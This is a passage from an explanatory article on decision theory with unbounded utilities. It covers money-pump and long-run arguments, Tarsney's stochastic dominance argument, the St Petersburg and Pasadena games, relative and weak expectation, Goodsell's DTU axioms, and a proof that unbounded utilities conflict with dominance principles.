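To rule this out, the money-pump argument needs a further premise, that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Its defenders ask why someone who has reached the second stage should choose what they like less because of a risk that has passed. The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that anyone who does not maximise expected utility will be, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, either "inconsistent or non-consequentialist over time". A resolute agent accepts being non-consequentialist in this sense, because their earlier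 plan affects what they do now. People often keep to plans, so the money pump alone does not show that resoluteness is irrational.

Resoluteness helps the traveller less. She can resolve not to pay the dollar, but she has no favourite among the plans that end in Athens, Berlin and Cairo, because whichever city a plan ends in, she prefers one of the other two.

Continuity is harder to defend with a money pump. Someone who regards salvation as infinitely good violates continuity, and will swap a good life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of salvation with a slightly worse life otherwise. The swap will almost certainly leave them worse off, but the loss is not guaranteed. If an almost certain loss is enough to show that they are irrational, it also counts against an expected utility maximiser who pays Bostrom's mugger.

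Even if money-pump arguments succeeded, they would not oblige Pascal to pay, because he can satisfy every axiom with bounded utilities. If his utilities are unbounded, two St Petersburg tickets are enough to lead him into a certain loss, and a premise of the money-pump arguments is that accepting such a loss is irrational. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* includes vulnerability to money pumps among the arguments against fanaticism, which means preferring an arbitrarily small chance of some large enough finite good to any sure finite good. Anyone who defends independence with money pumps therefore also has a reason to reject unbounded utilities.

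### What the law of large numbers promises

Another defence, which doesn't rely on the axioms, is that people who maximise expected utility end up with more utility over time. This requires utility to be a real quantity that one can add up across choices. If utility only summarises someone's preferences between gambles, a high total doesn't show that their life went well.

Suppose an agent takes the same gamble n times independently, and the gamble has finite expected utility. By the weak law of large numbers, for any margin, however small, the probability that the average utility falls within that margin of the expected utility approaches 1 as n grows. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, for example, there is about a 96% chance that between 40% and 60% land heads.

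A result about the limit is not enough, because nobody makes infinitely many choices. The blog post *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* gives the example of someone who minimises expected utility for their first 10^100 decisions and maximises it thereafter. In the limit their average is as good as a lifelong maximiser's. The post replies that averages often settle quickly, as they do with the coin, and that the choices need not be identical. With versions of the central limit theorem, it extends the argument to a series of different choices, under roughly these conditions:

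- There are many choices, their results are independent, and earlier choices do not affect which ones come later.
- Every option has a finite expected utility, and its results have a finite variance (a measure of how widely they spread).
- No single choice has vastly higher stakes than all the others.
- The utilities from separate choices add up to the total that the agent cares about.

The post illustrates the condition about earlier choices with a gambler who starts with £1 and repeatedly bets everything on a fair coin. Heads triples the money and tails loses it all. If utility is money, each bet is worth taking, because it turns £1 into an expected £1.50. After ten tosses the expected fortune is about £58, but the gambler has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of holding £59,049 and otherwise has nothing.

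### How long a long shot takes to pay

Long shots can meet all these conditions and still take far too long to average out. Suppose someone keeps buying tickets that each have a 1 in 10^15 chance of winning. The chance of no win in n attempts is (1 − 10^−15)^n, which is still about 37% after 10^15 attempts. Someone who bought a ticket every second for eighty years would have about a 1 in 400,000 chance of ever winning.

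Even after 10^15 attempts, the average is unlikely to be close to the expected value. A buyer who never wins receives nothing, and one who wins twice receives twice the expected amount. The buyer needs about 4 × 10^17 attempts for a 95% chance of an average within 10% of the expected value.

The St Petersburg gamble has no finite expectation, so its average winnings don't converge to a finite value as the number of plays grows. Suppose someone plays it 2^k times. About half of the plays end on the first flip and pay 2, which adds 1 to the average. About a quarter end on the second flip and pay 4, adding another 1. This continues up to flip k, on which about one play should end. The average is therefore about k, the base-2 logarithm of the number of plays, although a rare long run of tails can push it much higher. In the 1940s William Feller proved that the ratio of the average to this logarithm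 is very likely to be close to 1 when the number of plays is large enough.

| Number of plays | Typical average winnings |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10 |
| 1 million | about 20 |
| 1 billion | about 30 |
| 1 trillion | about 40 |

The average payoff would typically reach 100 only after about 10^30 plays. Someone who pays 40 a time for a million plays will probably lose about half of what they paid, even though every play has an infinite expected value.

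Other important choices may also lack a finite expectation. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution for the value of humanity's future that has no defined expectation. One such distribution is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The average of a million independent draws from it has the same spread as a single draw, so repetition doesn't reduce the risk.

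### From a probable average to a rational choice

Even if every condition holds, the law of large numbers shows only that a good average is very probable. Advice based on this result needs a principle for handling the remaining chance of a bad average. Weighting that chance by its probability and its badness would assume the expected utility rule, which the argument was meant to establish. The alternative is to ignore the chance because it is so small, but then Pascal can ignore the mugger's prize for the same reason.

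An endless series of long shots makes the problem worse. Suppose that in gamble n an agent wins 2^(n+1) utils with probability 1/2^n and otherwise loses 1. Every gamble has an expected utility slightly above 1, so a maximiser accepts them all. But the chance of winning even one gamble after the twentieth is less than one in a million. With probability 1 the wins eventually stop, and the total losses grow without limit. An agent who ignores small enough probabilities accepts only the early gambles and avoids these unlimited losses.

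A commenter on the blog post, who had devised another case of this kind, argued from it that either one should sometimes not maximise expected utility, or a policy can be rational even though it almost surely does worse in the long run than some alternative. But the long-run argument seems to depend on such a policy being irrational. The blogger conceded that perhaps one should not always maximise expected utility.

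In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao makes a more modest argument about moral decisions. He holds that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value every time when they consider each decision as part of a larger series. This is persuasive when good and bad luck are likely to balance out over the series, but much less so when the series consists of one-in-10^15 chances, because someone who takes one every second for eighty years will still almost certainly win nothing.

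In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) reports a general consensus that long-run arguments fail. He instead uses stochastic dominance to defend maximising expected value in ordinary cases, and this defence applies even to someone who will only ever make one choice.

### Why stochastic dominance is hard to reject

In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell explains the principle as a combination of plain dominance and the idea that only the probabilities of outcomes matter. Suppose one bet wins a scooter if a randomly drawn card is red, and another wins it if the card is a club. Neither bet dominates the other. But a bet on clubs is exactly as good as a bet on diamonds, since each has a 1 in 4 chance of winning, and the bet on red dominates the bet on diamonds. The bet on red is therefore better than the bet on clubs.

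Tarsney points out that the most widely discussed alternatives to expected utility theory, including those that allow extra aversion to risk, also satisfy stochastic dominance. But the principle seems to demand very little. It permits someone to prefer a 0.51 chance of saving ten lives to a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms permit this too, because utility need not rise in proportion to welfare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes.

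Tarsney's solution is to take into account everything else the agent cares about. He imagines that Methuselah is the only sentient being who will ever exist and has a single choice to make. Methuselah can have 100 happy years for certain, or a 1 in 10 chance of 1,500 happy years and otherwise none. The gamble offers more happy years in expectation, 150 rather than 100, but Tarsney thinks either choice is rational.

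He then adds a magic box that will give Methuselah a random number of extra years, happy if the number is positive and unhappy if it is negative. Unhappy years cancel happy ones. The number comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak, here at zero, and tails that shrink exponentially on both sides. Its scale is 10,000 years, so totals in the thousands are common in both directions. The chances of reaching various totals are now as follows:

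| Total happy years, minus unhappy ones | Chance with the sure 100 years | Chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| At least −10,000 | 81.79% | 81.86% |
| At least 100 | 50.00% | 50.21% |
| At least 10,000 | 18.58% | 18.69% |

The gamble also gives a better chance of reaching every other total, so it stochastically dominates the sure thing. Methuselah can no longer choose the 100 years to guarantee at least that many, because the box already makes his total uncertain.

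This is because the box spreads probability thinly over a wide range of totals. Adding 100 years lifts Methuselah over a given threshold only if the box would have left him less than 100 years short. Adding 1,500 years covers a gap fifteen times as wide, so it is nearly fifteen times as likely to make the difference. The gamble has only a 1 in 10 chance of winning, so it raises his chance of reaching the threshold by nearly one and a half times as much as the sure thing does, which is roughly the ratio of their expected values.

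### Where the requirement runs out

The effect of a prize stops growing in proportion to its size when the prize is much larger than the spread of the background. In an example from Tarsney, the background value again has a Laplace distribution, and the agent is 95% sure that it lies within 500 lives of zero. The agent can either do nothing or take an option with a 1/2 chance of causing one death and some smaller chance of saving lives.

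| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance at which its expected value becomes positive | Chance at which it stochastically dominates doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | about 0.25226 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | about 0.0030 |

For the smaller prize, stochastic dominance and expected value require the gamble at almost the same chance of success. For the larger prize, stochastic dominance requires it only when the chance reaches about twelve times the minimum under expected value. Between those two thresholds, stochastic dominance allows the agent to choose either option.

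A gamble with success probability p cannot raise the chance of reaching any threshold by more than p, however large the prize. Tarsney derives a rough limit from this. If the alternative is a sure benefit s, and the middle half of the background distribution covers a range of width R, a long shot cannot stochastically dominate the sure benefit when p is below about s/R. For a sure benefit of ten lives and a range of a billion lives, the limit is about 1 in 100 million.

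Tarsney thinks that for anyone who cares about the total value in the universe, the range should be at least a billion lives. At seventy years per life, that is about 2.6 × 10^13 happy days. If Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day, his limit is about 4 × 10^−14. His probability of 10^−16 is well below that, so he may keep the wallet. He may also refuse any larger promise as long as his probability stays below the limit, even if it doesn't keep falling as the promise grows.

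This freedom depends on how uncertain Pascal is about the rest of the universe. If the range were a trillion lives, his limit would be about 4 × 10^−17, and with a Laplace distribution he would have to pay for the 10^18 days. A trillion is not excessive, since Tarsney suggests that more than 10^21 vertebrates have lived on Earth. He accepts that stochastic dominance may require some gambles that look Pascalian, but he thinks this would be an important discovery about those gambles, not a reason to reject the principle.

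### Objections to the background argument

It seems odd that the welfare of creatures in distant galaxies could affect whether someone here should take a risk. Tarsney replies that for an agent who cares about total welfare, those creatures play the same role as Methuselah's box. This reply is much less persuasive for people who care only about their own village. Tarsney argues that such people are also very uncertain about how the village will fare, but he agrees that their uncertainty has a narrower spread.

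Tarsney's argument also requires a background distribution whose tails shrink no faster than exponentially, and the tails of an ordinary bell curve shrink faster. If Methuselah's box used a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10,000 years, the gamble would no longer stochastically dominate the sure thing, because the sure thing would protect better against totals more than six standard deviations below the average. Such totals have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring. Whether one is required to take an ordinary gamble can therefore depend on extremely improbable outcomes. Tarsney answers that giving any credence to a distribution with heavy tails gives one's overall distribution heavy tails too. This works only if one does not round small credences down to zero.

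Tarsney also claims that an option is rational whenever no alternative stochastically dominates it. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to leave two options unranked whenever neither dominates the other, and treats dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. The objection is strong when there is little background uncertainty, because Tarsney's theory then permits choosing a 0.51 chance of saving ten lives over a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000. But one can accept Tarsney's result about background uncertainty without accepting that every undominated option is rational. Anyone who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and always prefers more value to less must choose a stochastically dominant option when there is one. This includes people with bounded utility, so a bound does not protect Pascal from the mugger if Pascal's background uncertainty is wide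 enough.

The argument also assumes that one can place all outcomes on a single numerical scale. Russell describes a writer who wants good coffee and a calm café, and who regards neither as better, nor the two as equally good. The first café offers both with probability 2/3 and is otherwise closed, which ruins her day. The second offers both, only coffee or only calm, with probability 1/3 each. On the usual definition the first café stochastically dominates the second, since it is at least as likely to provide something at least as good as coffee alone, calm alone, or both. Yet if a ruined day is bad enough, the first café is clearly the worse choice. Russell repairs the definition by also comparing the chances of getting at least one of the two goods, which are 2/3 at the first café and 1 at the second.

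A more serious difficulty for Tarsney is that the universe may be infinite. His argument adds the results of a choice to a background total, and an infinite universe may have no such total. Tarsney assumes that some correct theory can compare infinite worlds, but he acknowledges that there is no agreement on what it is. He adds that infinite worlds threaten expected value reasoning at least as much as they threaten his argument.

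## Gambles with infinite or undefined expected utility

In Pascal's wager, many strategies maximise expected utility besides the one Pascal wanted, which was to wager for God outright. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. If God exists with positive probability p, this strategy gives them a p/2 chance of salvation, and infinity times p/2 is infinity. It therefore has the same expected utility as wagering outright, as does buying a lottery ticket and wagering for God only if it wins.

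The philosopher Antony Duff raised this objection in 1986, and Alan Hájek developed it in 2003. Hájek pointed out that people have some chance of ending up as believers whatever they do. Someone who ignores the question and goes for a walk might meet a persuasive preacher. If that chance is above zero, the walk has infinite expected utility too. Every option then ties, so maximising expected utility gives nobody a reason to wager.

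A defender of the wager can break ties in favour of the option with the best chance of salvation, but this adds a rule to Pascal's argument and gives up continuity. The defender could instead assign salvation an enormous but finite utility. Wagering outright would then beat tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, but not every positive probability of God's existence would be enough to justify wagering.

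### Tickets with the same infinite value

Finite prizes can produce the same kind of tie. The table compares an ordinary St Petersburg ticket with two variations, all settled by the same coin. Payoffs are in units of utility.

| First heads on flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | n, from 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2ⁿ |
| Ordinary ticket | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2ⁿ |
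| Ticket plus one | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 2ⁿ + 1 |
| Adjusted ticket | 1 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 2ⁿ |

All three have infinite expected utility, so the rule treats them as equally good. But the ticket plus one dominates the ordinary ticket, because it pays more however the coin lands.

The adjusted ticket pays 1 less than the ordinary one if heads first comes up on the first flip, 4 more if it first comes up on the second, and the same otherwise, so dominance cannot rank the two. Stochastic dominance cannot rank them either, because the adjusted ticket has a lower chance of paying at least 2 but a higher chance of paying at least 8. Yet the comparison looks easy, because the adjustment loses 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 in expectation and gains 4 × 1/4 = 1.

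### The Pasadena game

*Vexing expectations* (Nover and Hájek, 2004) describes a game that has no expected utility, finite or infinite. A fair coin is again flipped until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, the player receives 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even.

| First heads on flip | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
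| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 |

Added in this order, the terms approach the natural logarithm of 2, written ln 2, which is about 0.693. But the total depends on the order:

| Order | First terms | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the flips | 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … | ln 2, about 0.693 |
| One gain, then two losses | 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + … | half of ln 2, about 0.347 |
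| One gain, then four losses | 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/3 − … | 0 |
| Four gains, then one loss | 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/2 + … | twice ln 2, about 1.386 |

We can check the second row by subtracting the first loss in each group from the gain before it. The series becomes 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, and each term is half the matching term in the original series.

The terms can be ordered to produce any total, because the sum of the gains, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, grows without limit, and so does the sum of the losses. For example, we can reach 100 by adding gains until the total passes 100, subtracting one loss, adding gains until the total passes 100 again, and repeating. The terms shrink towards zero, so the total converges to 100. Adding enough gains between losses can also make the total grow without limit.

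A single spin of a wheel with sectors covering 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of its rim could offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities as the flips. The sectors have no first or last, so the payoffs and probabilities alone don't make the order of the flips the right one. The standard definition of an expectation therefore requires the total of the gains or the total of the losses to be finite.

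Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations in Order*, argued that decision theory is right to be sensitive to order, and that the game is a problem because the theory gives several conflicting answers. He presented the alternating St Petersburg game, which pays −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, as the real paradox. Multiplied by their probabilities, these payoffs become −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, so the running total keeps switching between −1 and 0 even when the terms are added in the order of the flips.

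Nover and Hájek also described the Altadena game, which pays one unit more than the Pasadena game in every outcome. It is clearly better but has no expectation either. Hájek and Nover's *Complex Expectations* discusses Terrence Fine's proof that the standard axioms are consistent with any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games. An agent could therefore satisfy those axioms and still prefer the Pasadena game to the Altadena game. Their *Perplexing expectations* suggests that further axioms of preference might settle what the Pasadena game is worth.

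### How undefined expectations spread

The Pasadena game can affect the choices of people who never play it. Suppose that tea has a utility of 5 and coffee a utility of 3, and that an agent thinks that, whichever they choose, there is a one-in-a-trillion chance they will have to play the Pasadena game instead. The expectation of choosing tea would then be slightly less than 5, plus a trillionth of the sum of the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. Rearranging the series can make that trillionth of the sum equal a million or minus a million, so choosing tea has no expectation, and neither does choosing coffee. Hájek has argued that any positive credence in playing such a game affects an agent's options in this way. The same difficulty arises for agents that consider every computable hypothesis.

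Independence partly solves the problem. Both drinks carry the same chance of the same game, so the agent can disregard that chance and order tea. This fails if the chance is one in a trillion with tea and two in a trillion with coffee, because the agent then has to know whether an extra one-in-a-trillion chance of playing is good or bad.

One could instead deny that anyone faces a gamble of this kind. Jeffrey thought nobody could honour the St Petersburg offer. Goodsell replies that the expectation can be infinite even if the chance of payment falls as the prize grows. If a casino pays a win on flip n with probability 1/n, the player's expectation is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. If it pays with probability 1/n², the expectation is only about 1.64. Jeffrey would therefore have to show that the chance of payment falls fast enough to keep the expectation finite.

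Martin Smith and Frank Hong argue that whatever an agent knows has probability 1, and that an agent knows an upper and lower limit on what any option could yield. On this view, a player might know that the coin won't land tails 100 times in a row, so the prizes that require such a run would have probability zero. Goodsell objects that seeing heads on the third flip would surely make the player more certain of this, and that the probabilities relevant to betting should reflect that increase. He also imagines a dart thrown at a board with infinitely many regions, each with some chance of being hit. A bet that pays 1 divided by the probability of the region hit has an infinite expectation, since each region contributes 1. Smith and Hong would need to explain why nobody could face that bet.

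The problem may also arise in real decisions. Wilkinson thinks it plausible that the value of humanity's future has no defined expectation. If so, people who rank options by that expectation can never judge one real option better than another. He argues that several proposed extensions of their rule also fail in this case, and he looks for a stronger one that succeeds.

### Relative expectation

Colyvan (2008), in *Relative Expectation Theory*, proposed comparing two options without first giving each a value. In each state, one subtracts the utility of option B from the utility of option A, and multiplies the difference by the probability of the state:

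p₁ × (a₁ − b₁) + p₂ × (a₂ − b₂) + p₃ × (a₃ − b₃) + …

A is better if the total is positive. The ticket plus one is worth 1 more than the ordinary ticket in every state, so it is better by 1. For the adjusted ticket, the total is −1 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 0.5, so it is better than the ordinary ticket, as common sense suggests. The Altadena game is better than the Pasadena game by 1.

Colyvan argued earlier, in *No expectations* (2006), that the Pasadena game reveals a limitation of standard decision theory and that dominance reasoning can largely overcome it. Relative expectation extends dominance reasoning to cases where one option is better in some states and worse in others. In ordinary cases, it agrees with expected utility.

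The rule cannot compare the Pasadena game with a sure amount. Subtracting 0.5 from every payoff, for example, leaves a series whose sum still depends on the order of its terms. The rule also cannot rank the ticket plus one above the ordinary ticket if the two are decided by separate coins. The ordinary ticket then sometimes pays far more than the other and sometimes far less, and the expected gains and losses are both infinite. This is hard to accept, because using a separate coin doesn't make the ticket plus one any worse, and it still has a better chance of reaching every level of payoff.

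In Pascal's wager, the rule has to subtract infinity from infinity whenever both options lead to salvation. If we stipulate that identical outcomes differ by zero, wagering outright beats tossing a coin to decide. But the stipulation doesn't help someone choosing between two ways of life if each could lead to salvation in cases where the other would not, because the total would then include both plus infinity and minus infinity.

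In 2009, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane developed the related principle that if two gambles are equally good, gaining one and giving up the other is exactly as good as getting nothing. Goodsell considers a stronger version, on which A is better than B exactly when the gamble A − B is better than getting nothing, even if A − B has no expectation. But Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that their principle conflicts with the view that two gambles are equally good if they give the same outcomes the same probabilities, and they gave up that view. Goodsell keeps it, because he thinks the drawbacks of rejecting it outweigh the benefits of the new principle.

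### Weak expectation

In *Strong and weak expectations*, Easwaran (2008) suggested that the results of repeated play might constrain the value of a single game. A gamble's weak expectation is a number v such that, for any margin, the probability that the average payoff of n plays falls within that margin of v approaches 1 as n grows. By the weak law of large numbers, every gamble with a finite expectation has a weak expectation equal to it. The Pasadena game also has a weak expectation, which is ln 2.

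A gamble must meet two conditions to have a weak expectation. First, the expectation calculated from only the payoffs between −t and t must approach a single number as t grows. Second, large payoffs must be rare enough that t multiplied by the chance of gaining or losing more than t approaches zero. In the Pasadena game, the payoff on flip 10 has a size of 102.4, and the chance of gaining or losing at least that much is 1 in 512, so the product is 0.2. At flip 100 the product is 0.02. In the St Petersburg game, the chance of winning at least 2ⁿ is 2/2ⁿ, so the product is 2 however large the prize.

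The average payoff over repeated Pasadena games settles slowly. After a million plays, the largest payoff is typically around 50,000 in size, enough to shift the average by 0.05. If play never stops, payoffs large enough to shift the average by any given amount will almost surely keep occurring. But they become so rare that at any particular late stage the average is very probably close to ln 2. Easwaran calls the expectation weak because the average converges only in this sense.

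Weak expectation values the Pasadena game at ln 2 (about 0.693) and the Altadena game at ln 2 + 1 whichever coin is used. It also solves the tea and coffee problem, since a one-in-a-trillion chance of the Pasadena game now adds only a trillionth of 0.693. But it doesn't rank any of the three St Petersburg tickets.

A game can also lack a weak expectation even though its terms, each a payoff multiplied by its probability, are those of the Pasadena game. Bartha (2016) gives an example, the Arroyo game, in *Making Do Without Expectations*. It pays 2 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/6, 4 with probability 1/12, and so on, so its terms are again 1, −1/2, 1/3 and so on. But the chance of a payoff of size n + 1 or more is 1/n, so the size multiplied by the chance approaches 1 instead of zero. Bartha proposes a theory of relative utilities in place of expectations.

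In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth. Even in the original game, someone who plays once has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 and a 1/4 chance of losing 2, and cannot receive anything close to the weak expectation of 0.693. Easwaran's proposal therefore needs a reason why someone who will play only once should care about the average of a million plays. Long-run arguments for maximising ordinary expectations face the same difficulty.

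### Goodsell's axioms

Instead of proposing another formula, Goodsell asks how many of the classical axioms an agent can keep if utility is unbounded. His theory, called DTU, appears in his dissertation and in *Decision theory unbound* (2024). Its axioms are, in words:

- The ranking of prospects is complete and transitive.
- The sure-thing principle holds, so the agent can ignore any event on which two prospects are equally good.
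- An option that stochastically dominates another is better.
- Every outcome has a finite utility, and for every number, positive or negative, some outcome has that utility.
- Any assignment of outcomes to the results of an endless series of coin flips counts as a prospect.

The last two axioms admit the St Petersburg gamble, which the classical theories exclude. Goodsell omits continuity for prospects because it would fail for this gamble. By stochastic dominance, the St Petersburg gamble is better than any single outcome, so any positive chance of playing it, with nothing otherwise, is better than a sure 10. Continuity would require some mixture of the gamble and nothing to be exactly as good as 10, but no mixture is.

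The axioms imply that the agent maximises expected utility over prospects with finitely many outcomes. They also imply that the agent ranks the ticket plus one above the ordinary ticket, even when the coins are separate. The agent must also rank the adjusted ticket above the ordinary one, since the sure-thing principle lets the agent ignore everything after the second flip.

### The consistency proof

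To show that the axioms don't contradict one another, Goodsell constructs a ranking that satisfies all of them. He caps every payoff, which gives every prospect a finite expectation. With a cap of 1,024, for example, any larger gain counts as 1,024 and any larger loss as −1,024. The St Petersburg ticket then has an expectation of 11, because the first ten flips contribute 1 each and all later flips together contribute another 1. With a cap of 2^20, about a million, its expectation is 21.

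One prospect ranks at least as high as another if its capped expectation is at least as high at every cap above some level. The St Petersburg ticket therefore ranks above any sure finite amount, such as 10, because its capped expectation exceeds that amount once the cap is high enough. The ranking satisfies independence because the capped expectation of a mixture is the mixture of the capped expectations. It also satisfies stochastic dominance because moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones raises the capped expectation at every sufficiently high cap.

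The ranking does not yet compare the alternating St Petersburg game with a sure −1/2, because the game's capped expectation keeps swinging between −1/3 and −2/3 as the cap rises. To fill such gaps, Goodsell uses an ultrafilter, which sorts sets of caps into decisive and indecisive ones. For any set of caps, either the set or its complement is decisive. The overlap of two decisive sets is also decisive, and no set with an upper limit is decisive. One prospect is then at least as good as another if its capped expectation is at least as high at every cap in some decisive set.

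The proof that a suitable ultrafilter exists relies on the axiom of choice and doesn't construct one. Goodsell reports Luc Lauwers's 2016 result that completeness is unacceptable to constructivists, mathematicians who accept that something exists only if one can construct it. The consistency proof shows that a complete ranking is possible, but it doesn't give an agent a procedure for finding out how that ranking orders every pair of gambles.

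### The principle Goodsell gives up

The axioms remain consistent because they do not include the Countable Sure-Thing principle. Suppose the possibilities are divided into a finite or infinite list of events, each with positive probability. Under this principle, A is better than B if it is at least as good given each event and better given at least one. The ordinary sure-thing principle supports this inference only when the list is finite.

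The infinite version of the principle must be rejected because it gives contradictory rankings of two St Petersburg tickets with separate coins. Whatever the first ticket pays, the second, still unplayed, is better than that prize. The infinite version therefore implies that the second ticket is better than the first before either coin is flipped, but the same reasoning implies that the first is better than the second.

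Goodsell regards this failure as one more surprising result of reasoning about infinity. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, defend the principle and conclude that people whose preferences lead to the St Petersburg paradox are making a mistake.

Without the infinite principle, the axioms don't imply that an agent should always maximise expected utility, even when the expectations are finite. A gamble that pays n with probability 1/2ⁿ has an expectation of 2, but its capped expectation is below 2 at every cap. Goodsell's ranking therefore places it below a sure 2. He also constructs a ranking that ignores differences that shrink to zero, which makes the gamble and the sure 2 equally good. Both rankings satisfy the axioms. Goodsell argues in his dissertation that one should not accept the full expected utility rule, because extending it from finitely many outcomes to infinitely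 many is so similar to the step he has rejected.

The axioms also leave the Pasadena game without a definite value. With equal caps on gains and losses, its capped expectation approaches ln 2. The proof also works with unequal caps, and if the cap on losses is always the square of the cap on gains, the limit is half of ln 2. Unequal caps have an even larger effect on a symmetric St Petersburg gamble, in which an extra coin decides whether the player wins or loses 2ⁿ. Depending on the caps, this gamble can be better than every outcome, worse than every outcome, or exactly as good as any particular one.

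### Exact values from symmetry

*Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell 2025) adds principles that settle many of these cases. Multiplying every payoff of two gambles by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every payoff, should not change how the gambles are ranked. Turning every gain into an equal loss and every loss into an equal gain should reverse the ranking.

Goodsell's principles concern replacing outcomes with different ones, and they require that nothing matters about the outcomes except their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. This goes beyond the freedom to choose the zero and unit of utility, which only lets an agent relabel the same outcomes, as when we convert a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Goodsell proves that the principles are consistent with DTU but don't follow from it, so whether to accept them is a further philosophical question.

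They give the alternating St Petersburg game a value of exactly −1/2:

1. There is a 1/2 chance that the first flip lands heads and pays −2. Otherwise the player faces the same game with every payoff multiplied by −2.
2. Suppose the game is better than a sure −1/2. Multiplying by −2 reverses the ranking, so the multiplied game is worse than a sure 1.
3. The original game is therefore worse than an even chance of −2 or 1, which has an expectation of −1/2. This contradicts the supposition.
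4. Supposing that the game is worse than −1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. Completeness leaves only the possibility that they are equally good.

To value the Pasadena game, Goodsell adds an axiom about limits. Suppose a sequence of gambles approaches gamble A, in the sense that the expected difference in utility shrinks to zero. If every gamble in the sequence is at least as good as B, then so is A. This axiom restores the full expected utility rule, and with the symmetry principles it also yields Colyvan's relative expectation.

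Goodsell then increases the losses in the Pasadena game until the terms are 1, −1, 1/3, −1/3 and so on. This change makes the game worse by (1 − 1/2) + (1/3 − 1/4) + … = ln 2. He proves from the symmetry principles that the new game is exactly as good as zero, so the Pasadena game is worth ln 2. Hájek had already found that several proposals besides Easwaran's lead to this value.

The different approaches give these results:

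| Comparison | Relative expectation | Weak expectation | DTU | DTU with symmetry and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket plus one or ordinary ticket, same coin | Plus one | No ranking | Plus one | Plus one |
| Ticket plus one or ordinary ticket, separate coins | No ranking | No ranking | Plus one | Plus one |
| Pasadena game or a sure 0.5 | No ranking | Pasadena | Not settled | Pasadena |
| Arroyo game or a sure 0.5 | No ranking | No ranking | Not settled | Arroyo |
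| Alternating St Petersburg game or a sure −1 | No ranking | No ranking | Not settled | Alternating game |

The extended theory also assigns any symmetric gamble the value at its centre, so a gamble with a Cauchy distribution centred on 7 is exactly as good as a guaranteed 7. Goodsell leaves open whether his axioms imply Easwaran's rule in general. If they don't, the axioms leave the value of some gambles with a weak expectation undetermined.

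If the Pasadena game is worth ln 2, a tiny chance of playing it has almost no effect on whether to order tea or coffee, but a tiny chance of the St Petersburg gamble can still determine the choice. Suppose the agent thinks that ordering tea has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a St Petersburg ticket, and ordering coffee a two-in-a-trillion chance. The chance common to both cancels out, and coffee's extra one-in-a-trillion chance outweighs any finite advantage of tea. DTU therefore requires the agent to order coffee, even if the coffee is certain to be poisoned whenever it doesn't lead to a ticket.

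## Why unbounded utility conflicts with dominance principles

Relative expectation, weak expectation and Goodsell's axioms all extend expected utility to gambles it cannot value, but no extension can remove every difficulty. Once outcomes can be good enough, some plausible principles about preference contradict one another, so no ranking of prospects can satisfy them all.

### A prospect that is better than itself

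A short proof of this kind uses three principles:

- Antisymmetry: it is never the case that A is better than B and B is better than A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an outcome X₀ and an endless series of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, each more than twice as good as the last when measured from X₀. This means that a coin flip between X₀ and X₁ is better than X₀ for certain, a coin flip between X₀ and X₂ is better than X₁ for certain, a coin flip between X₀ and X₄ is better than X₂ for certain, and so on.
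- Dominance over infinite mixtures: take two mixtures with the same list of probabilities, which may be endless. If each part of the first is better than the matching part of the second, the first mixture is better.

For someone who values every happy day equally, X₀ could be no extra happy days, and the other outcomes could be 1, 3, 9 and 27 extra happy days, and so on. Now consider this prospect, in which each fraction is the chance of the outcome beside it:

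L = 1/2 X₀ + 1/4 X₁ + 1/8 X₂ + 1/16 X₄ + …

Each outcome in L is worse than a coin flip between X₀ and the next outcome in the series. Suppose we replace every outcome with that coin flip:

| Chance | Part of L | Replacement | Happy days before | Average happy days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | X₀ | 1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₁ | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | X₁ | 1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₂ | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1/8 | X₂ | 1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₄ | 3 | 4.5 |
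| 1/16 | X₄ | 1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₈ | 9 | 13.5 |

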